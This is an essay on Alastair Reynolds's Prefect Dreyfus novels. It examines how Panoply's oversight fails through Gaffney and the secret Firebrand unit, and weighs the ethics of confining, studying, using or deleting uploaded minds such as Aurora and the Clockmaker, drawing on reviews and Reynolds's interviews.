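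Panoply's internal checks also fail. Gaffney, the head of Internal Security, was supposed to catch disloyal prefects, but he was Aurora's ally. While Dreyfus was out of contact, Gaffney manipulated the senior prefects into voting Aumonier out of office. The power to remove a supreme prefect is a sensible safeguard, but he used it to help Aurora at a critical moment. He later killed the Conjoiner witness Clepsydra and framed Dreyfus for it, and was exposed only when he tried to interrogate Dreyfus.

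Gaffney betrays Panoply out of frustration at abuses he was not allowed to stop. Wider powers might have kept him loyal, but they would also have angered the many citizens who already thought Panoply had too much power. Some habitats were leaving for that reason. Devon Garlin, who leads the call to secede, accuses the prefects, Dreyfus above all, of usurping authority. By the time of *Machine Vendetta*, a dozen or so habitats have left. Aumonier still keeps their images on her wall and thinks of them as "her children", an attitude much like the one Garlin objected to.

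Losing a dozen habitats out of ten thousand is a small penalty, but it is the only one the public manages to impose, and it was for an offence everyone could see. No habitat could secede over Firebrand or Dreyfus's bargain with Aurora, because the public didn't know about them. When Dreyfus finally confides in another prefect, the only remaining check is her conscience, as she decides whether to do her duty and report him.

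How much readers can learn about real institutions from Panoply's failures depends on how believable Panoply is. In his Strange Horizons review of the first book, Martin Lewis complains that the senior prefects are "venal, petty fools", the stock out-of-touch superiors of a maverick policeman, and that Reynolds repeatedly puts plot before realism. This flaw does weaken the scenes in which the senior prefects depose Aumonier. If oversight fails because the overseers are idiots, the remedy is to appoint better ones, and the reader learns little about how oversight should work.

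A long Goodreads review of the third book makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Dreyfus and his friends are too upright for the conflict between the law and Panoply's authority to become a real dilemma. That is too harsh, because Dreyfus has secretly let Aurora into the police computers. His bargain and Firebrand both show institutional failure better than anything the senior prefects do. In both cases, capable, well-meaning people broke the rules for reasons they could defend, and a wiser council could not have stopped them because they never told it what they were doing.

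## Is it wrong to confine, use or destroy such a mind?

Dreyfus and other prefects call Aurora and the Clockmaker monsters, according to SciFi Mind. The name fits what they have done, but it doesn't settle how others may treat them. A decent government may lock up a human murderer for life, but it may not torture or experiment on him. Whether similar limits protect the two machines depends partly on how much of a person each one is.

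### What claims the machines have

If Aurora or the Clockmaker can suffer, that is a reason not to make it suffer, whether or not it was once human. Talking to them can't show whether they suffer, because in this universe even a beta-level, which only imitates a person in software, can converse like a human. Better evidence is that each began as a scan of a living person. If feeling depends on how a brain is organised, a good enough copy should feel too. This won't persuade anyone who thinks feeling requires living tissue, and a fictional example can't prove them wrong.

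Their human past gives a more specific reason not to destroy them. The Eighty went to Calvin Sylveste hoping to live on as copies. If Aurora did survive this way, she is the woman who volunteered, and destroying her would kill that woman a second time. She has changed enormously since then, but people also change over a long life without losing their right to live.

The Clockmaker is a harder case because aliens rebuilt it. If part of Philip Lascaille survived the rebuilding, he can still be wronged. Otherwise, the Clockmaker is a new creature and is owed only what any mind that can suffer is owed.

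Lascaille has the stronger grievance, since Aurora's original agreed to her scan and he apparently did not agree to his. The Clockmaker exists only because other people scanned Lascaille and sent the copy to the Shrouders. They let the world believe that he had killed himself, but if they used a method like Sylveste's, which killed its subjects, they murdered him by scanning him.

The Clockmaker's history lessens its guilt somewhat, because it did not choose what others made of it. But it spared Dreyfus when it had a reason to, so it can evidently hold back, and that makes it harder to excuse the earlier murders as something it could not help.

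### Dreyfus's promise

Dreyfus seems to mean it when he promises the Clockmaker justice for Lascaille, even though he makes the promise while Panoply is losing a war and could be offering it as a bribe. At the end of *The Prefect*, with the Clockmaker gone and Aurora's attack broken, Dreyfus begins preparing to investigate Lascaille's death. He may fear what the Clockmaker would do if he broke his word, but he is also doing what a detective ordinarily does for a victim. He may even be exceeding his authority, since Panoply generally leaves murder to local constables.

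Dreyfus's promise commits him to treating the Clockmaker as a person, because nobody can owe justice to a piece of equipment. He can't consistently also treat it as a dangerous object that Panoply may keep, take apart or throw away as it likes. The promise doesn't strictly commit him to the view that the Clockmaker is Lascaille, since a detective might say the same thing to a dead man's brother.

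Dreyfus's promise of justice does not give the Clockmaker an amnesty either. If the Clockmaker is enough of a person to receive justice, it must also answer for its own killings, and its victims' families have as strong a claim on Dreyfus as it does. It attacked Jane Aumonier, one of his oldest friends, and his wife is still recovering from the disaster at the institute. To be consistent, Dreyfus would have to pursue both Lascaille's killers and the Clockmaker.

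Dreyfus has reason to distrust his feelings about such cases. Early in Reynolds's first Dreyfus novel, after the lockdown of House Perigal leaves six people dead, he admits to Aumonier that he feels "as if a debt has been settled", and adds that this isn't a good way for a prefect to feel. She answers that it's human. The Clockmaker also wants a debt settled, and Dreyfus has committed to settling it lawfully.

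The first book ends before he can make an arrest. Reynolds told Vaz (2012), the editor of the magazine Something Wicked, that he doesn't much like fiction that ties up every loose end. Crime fiction is one of his models, and he said that in most good examples "you don't find out everything at the end". The open ending fits that preference, and it also means Reynolds doesn't have to show what justice for Lascaille would look like with the Clockmaker as the complainant.

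### Holding, studying and using the Clockmaker

The case for force rests on defending other people. When the Clockmaker was killing people in the research institute, Panoply was entitled to stop it, even by destroying it, if nothing gentler would have worked in time. The wrong done to Lascaille doesn't change that, because the people the Clockmaker was killing had not wronged him. The serious objection to using nuclear weapons is that humans might still have been inside.

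Once Panoply had the surviving remnant in custody, self-defence no longer justified killing it unless no prison could hold it, because a helpless prisoner is not attacking anyone. That exception is a real one for the Clockmaker, which had survived nuclear weapons and later walked out of its hiding place as soon as it had a reason to go. Someone in favour of destroying it could argue that every year of keeping it alive put millions of people at risk for the sake of one killer. That argument is strong, but it would have been stronger if Panoply had first made an honest attempt to build a secure prison.

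Holding the Clockmaker to protect people is therefore defensible only if the danger is real, the conditions are no harsher than safety requires, and somebody other than the jailers can check both. Even House Perigal, an accused habitat, gets more safeguards than the Clockmaker. Dreyfus hands its ruler a written summary of the case, Thalia Ng takes away a thousand days of data in triplicate, and Aumonier says that the habitat can rejoin the Glitter Band if the evidence turns up nothing. The Clockmaker's guilt was not in question, but its treatment needed outside review, and Firebrand, the secret unit that kept it, answered to nobody.

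Studying the Clockmaker is harder to defend, although some research might have served safety, for instance by showing how to build a better cell. Aumonier, who was responsible for everyone's safety, had ordered the unit to close, and its members carried on. A prisoner's guilt doesn't justify experimenting on it. This prisoner was also a copy that others had already treated as a specimen when they sent it to the Shrouders, so Firebrand was repeating part of the original crime. Research also gives jailers a motive to keep a dangerous captive when getting rid of it would be safer, and the 960 residents of Ruskin-Sartorious died because of a project they had never heard of.

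Dreyfus did the Clockmaker little or no wrong by enlisting it as a weapon against Aurora. He told it what she was doing, but he didn't force it to fight or give it orders. It also had its own quarrel with her, since she had already tried to destroy it. Aurora much more clearly used minds as tools when she enslaved the captive Conjoiners to see the future for her. If Dreyfus wronged anyone, it was the citizens, who now had a second killer loose in their networks. His defence is that in Panoply's own simulations, the organisation had virtually no chance without help.

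The years of stalemate that follow are more troubling. Panoply comes to rely on each machine hunting the other, and Dreyfus secretly helps Aurora keep up the fight. Panoply did not start the feud, but it has an interest in the feud never ending. If the two machines are persons, this is like relying on two prisoners to keep fighting each other because it makes the guards safer.

Catopsis, the project to trap both Aurora and the Clockmaker, would at least have stopped their fight, but it might not have been merciful. When Ng cuts House Perigal off from the outside network, a technician loses contact with the wider world for the first time in his life, and she imagines it must have felt "like the drop of a guillotine". The citizens panic at once, though they still have their bodies, their homes and one another. Aurora has lived in the networks for decades, and sealing her off from them would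 take away nearly everything she has. Panoply could still be justified in doing it, given how many people she has killed. But its officers protect network access as a basic right, so they could hardly call cutting her off a mild measure.

### The scarab and the limbo

The novels also contain human prisoners, including Aumonier, who runs Panoply. The scarab that the Clockmaker fixed to her neck has cut her off from ordinary company for roughly a decade. A tether stops Dreyfus halfway across her office, apparently because anyone who came too close would put her life in danger. She normally attends meetings of the senior prefects as a projection. When Dreyfus asks why she has sent for him, she suggests "The warmth of human companionship?", but he doesn't believe that's the reason. In the sample of *Machine Vendetta* on BingeBooks, she still works weightless.

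Aumonier's confinement protects nobody. The Clockmaker imposed it for no apparent purpose, whereas Panoply had good reason to fear the Clockmaker, so the two cases are morally very different. The captives' situations are more alike, since each is alive, isolated and under guard because of what might happen if someone made a mistake. Aumonier has work, respect and loyal friends, but the isolation has still damaged her, and Dreyfus finds her face an "emotionless mask". Firebrand therefore had no grounds for assuming that solitude would not harm a mind copied from a man.

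The second novel adds prisoners who have done nothing wrong. Publishers Weekly's review, *Elysium Fire* (2018), lists "a limbo where copies of the dead can be kept and interrogated" among the book's ideas. Dreyfus interviews the wildfire victims through such copies. Letson calls them personality recordings and finds that the prefects' interviews, including those with the dead, mostly reveal lives of "quite ordinary ordinariness". By *Machine Vendetta*, the stored dead have their own area of Panoply, the Necropolis.

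If a beta-level has no feelings, the limbo only stores data that investigators can query by voice. If it has any, Panoply is holding innocent people for questioning with no release date, which is worse than anything it does to the Clockmaker in the name of safety. Dreyfus is trying to save the next victims, and a human witness would usually want to help. That purpose doesn't remove the problem, because a human witness can also go home afterwards.

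Some evidence suggests that Reynolds wants readers to compare these forms of confinement. In the opening chapter of *The Prefect*, Dreyfus seals a habitat for up to a century, and the next chapter begins with the tether stopping him in front of Aumonier. Ng later reports that House Perigal had biased at least eight polls, all on relatively minor issues, and a senior prefect promptly concludes that the lockdown can hold. Panoply is severe with everybody, so its severity towards machines is not just prejudice against them. In the third book, Reynolds has Dreyfus meet the Clockmaker, a killer copied from a dead man, in the Necropolis, where copies of the dead are stored.

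All these scenes also serve the plot. The tether establishes the Clockmaker as a threat, and the Necropolis is a good place for a sinister meeting. Martin Lewis, in Strange Horizons, thinks Reynolds understands future technology and society far better than individual people, which is a reason not to credit the first novel with a worked-out moral theory. Publishers Weekly is more generous about the second, saying it draws readers into "intriguing speculation about human identity and potential". Most likely, Reynolds deliberately put the captives near one another, and readers supply most of the argument about what Panoply owes the machines.

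### Deleting a felon's copies

The law in this universe protects simulations very unevenly, and those of criminals least. In Reynolds's glossary, eraserheads work for a body called the Ferrisville Convention and may "impound and delete" every copy of a felon. The entry doesn't mention Panoply, so it isn't evidence of what Dreyfus is allowed to do.

The policy makes little sense if the simulations are only goods, even though "impound" is a word for goods, because nobody erases every photograph of a convicted murderer. It is presumably meant to stop the felon from escaping punishment by living on as a copy. The entry on "neural death" supports this reading. The term refers to the enforced destruction of the brain's fine structure, so that nobody can use a scanner to resurrect the person. Together the two measures would make an execution final in a society where death has become partly reversible.

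Suppose an alpha-level copy does continue the felon's life. Deleting a copy made after the crime at least punishes a mind that remembers committing it. But a copy made ten years earlier has done nothing, and the eraserhead kills it for what a different branch of the same life later did. A beta-level that only imitates the felon has not committed the crime either. The rule covers all of these simulations, so it holds them guilty as if they were people without giving them the hearing a person would get.

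Dreyfus's promise to the Clockmaker supports the opposite view, because it lets a copy inherit a claim to justice. A fair rule would have to give a copy the debts and grievances its original had at the time of the scan, and hold each responsible only for its own actions after that. Under that rule, the Clockmaker may demand justice for what happened to Lascaille, but Lascaille is not to blame for what the Clockmaker did. Jeapes notices that people in *Machine Vendetta* still blame the living for the sins of their ancestors, and the eraserhead does much the same thing to copies.

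### What Reynolds has said

Reynolds's interviews give little support for citing him on either side of this argument. In 2010 a reader on the blog of Joseph Mallozzi, who worked on the television series *Stargate Universe*, asked him about the Machine People in his novel *House of Suns* and whether he expected machines to become truly sentient. Reynolds replied that he had been happy to assume sentient machines for that book, but that this was "not a central belief". He often adopts an idea for a single novel to see where it leads.

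In the same exchange he described the destruction of an earlier machine race in *House of Suns* as a "crime" and a "genocide". He also said that he had been playing with ideas of prejudice in portraying the Machine People, although he had slanted his portrayal of two of them. So he has written a story in which killing machines is a great wrong, and he describes it that way himself. But he was discussing the destruction of a whole people in another book, so we can't infer from this what he thinks Panoply should do with a murderer.

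Lightspeed's *Alastair Reynolds*, a 2012 interview about his novel *Blue Remembered Earth*, shows the risk of treating his characters' opinions as his own. One character predicts that the difference between humans and robots will some day seem as insignificant as that between Protestants and Catholics. Reynolds called this "a flippant line of dialogue", meant to show how someone a few hundred years from now might look back on present arguments. Speaking for himself, he said that humans and robots could well converge, as robots become more autonomous and people in space become a little more like machines.

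Reynolds has talked about uploading mainly as a writer explaining his influences. He told The Cyberdelic Podcast that cyberpunk writers of the 1980s assumed technologies such as mind uploading would split humanity into factions, and that he adopted the idea because factions generate stories. He also said that people already carry working models of one another's minds in their heads. A beta-level is roughly that kind of model, built in software and able to reply, though he was not talking about simulations.

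In Ross Johnson's 2018 interview for Barnes & Noble, Reynolds discussed *Elysium Fire* but not the rights of Aurora or the Clockmaker. He placed himself "mostly on the cautious side of optimistic" about technology, and his doubts were about social media. He said he included scenes from the villains' point of view because the television thriller *24* always showed both sides of the drama. This storytelling choice doesn't show that he thinks the villains have a case.

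Reynolds's best-known machines are minds with desires, and he has been much less taken with today's image generators. Around the turn of 2023, a reader of his blog asked what he thought of them. Reynolds had tried one, found it unsatisfying and decided that he would rather get some paints out. AI art leaves him cold, as AI music does, because he knows there is "no intention behind it". His objection is about art and doesn't address whether a machine could have moral standing. It also wouldn't apply to the Clockmaker's clocks, since the Clockmaker has intentions, whatever it meant by them.
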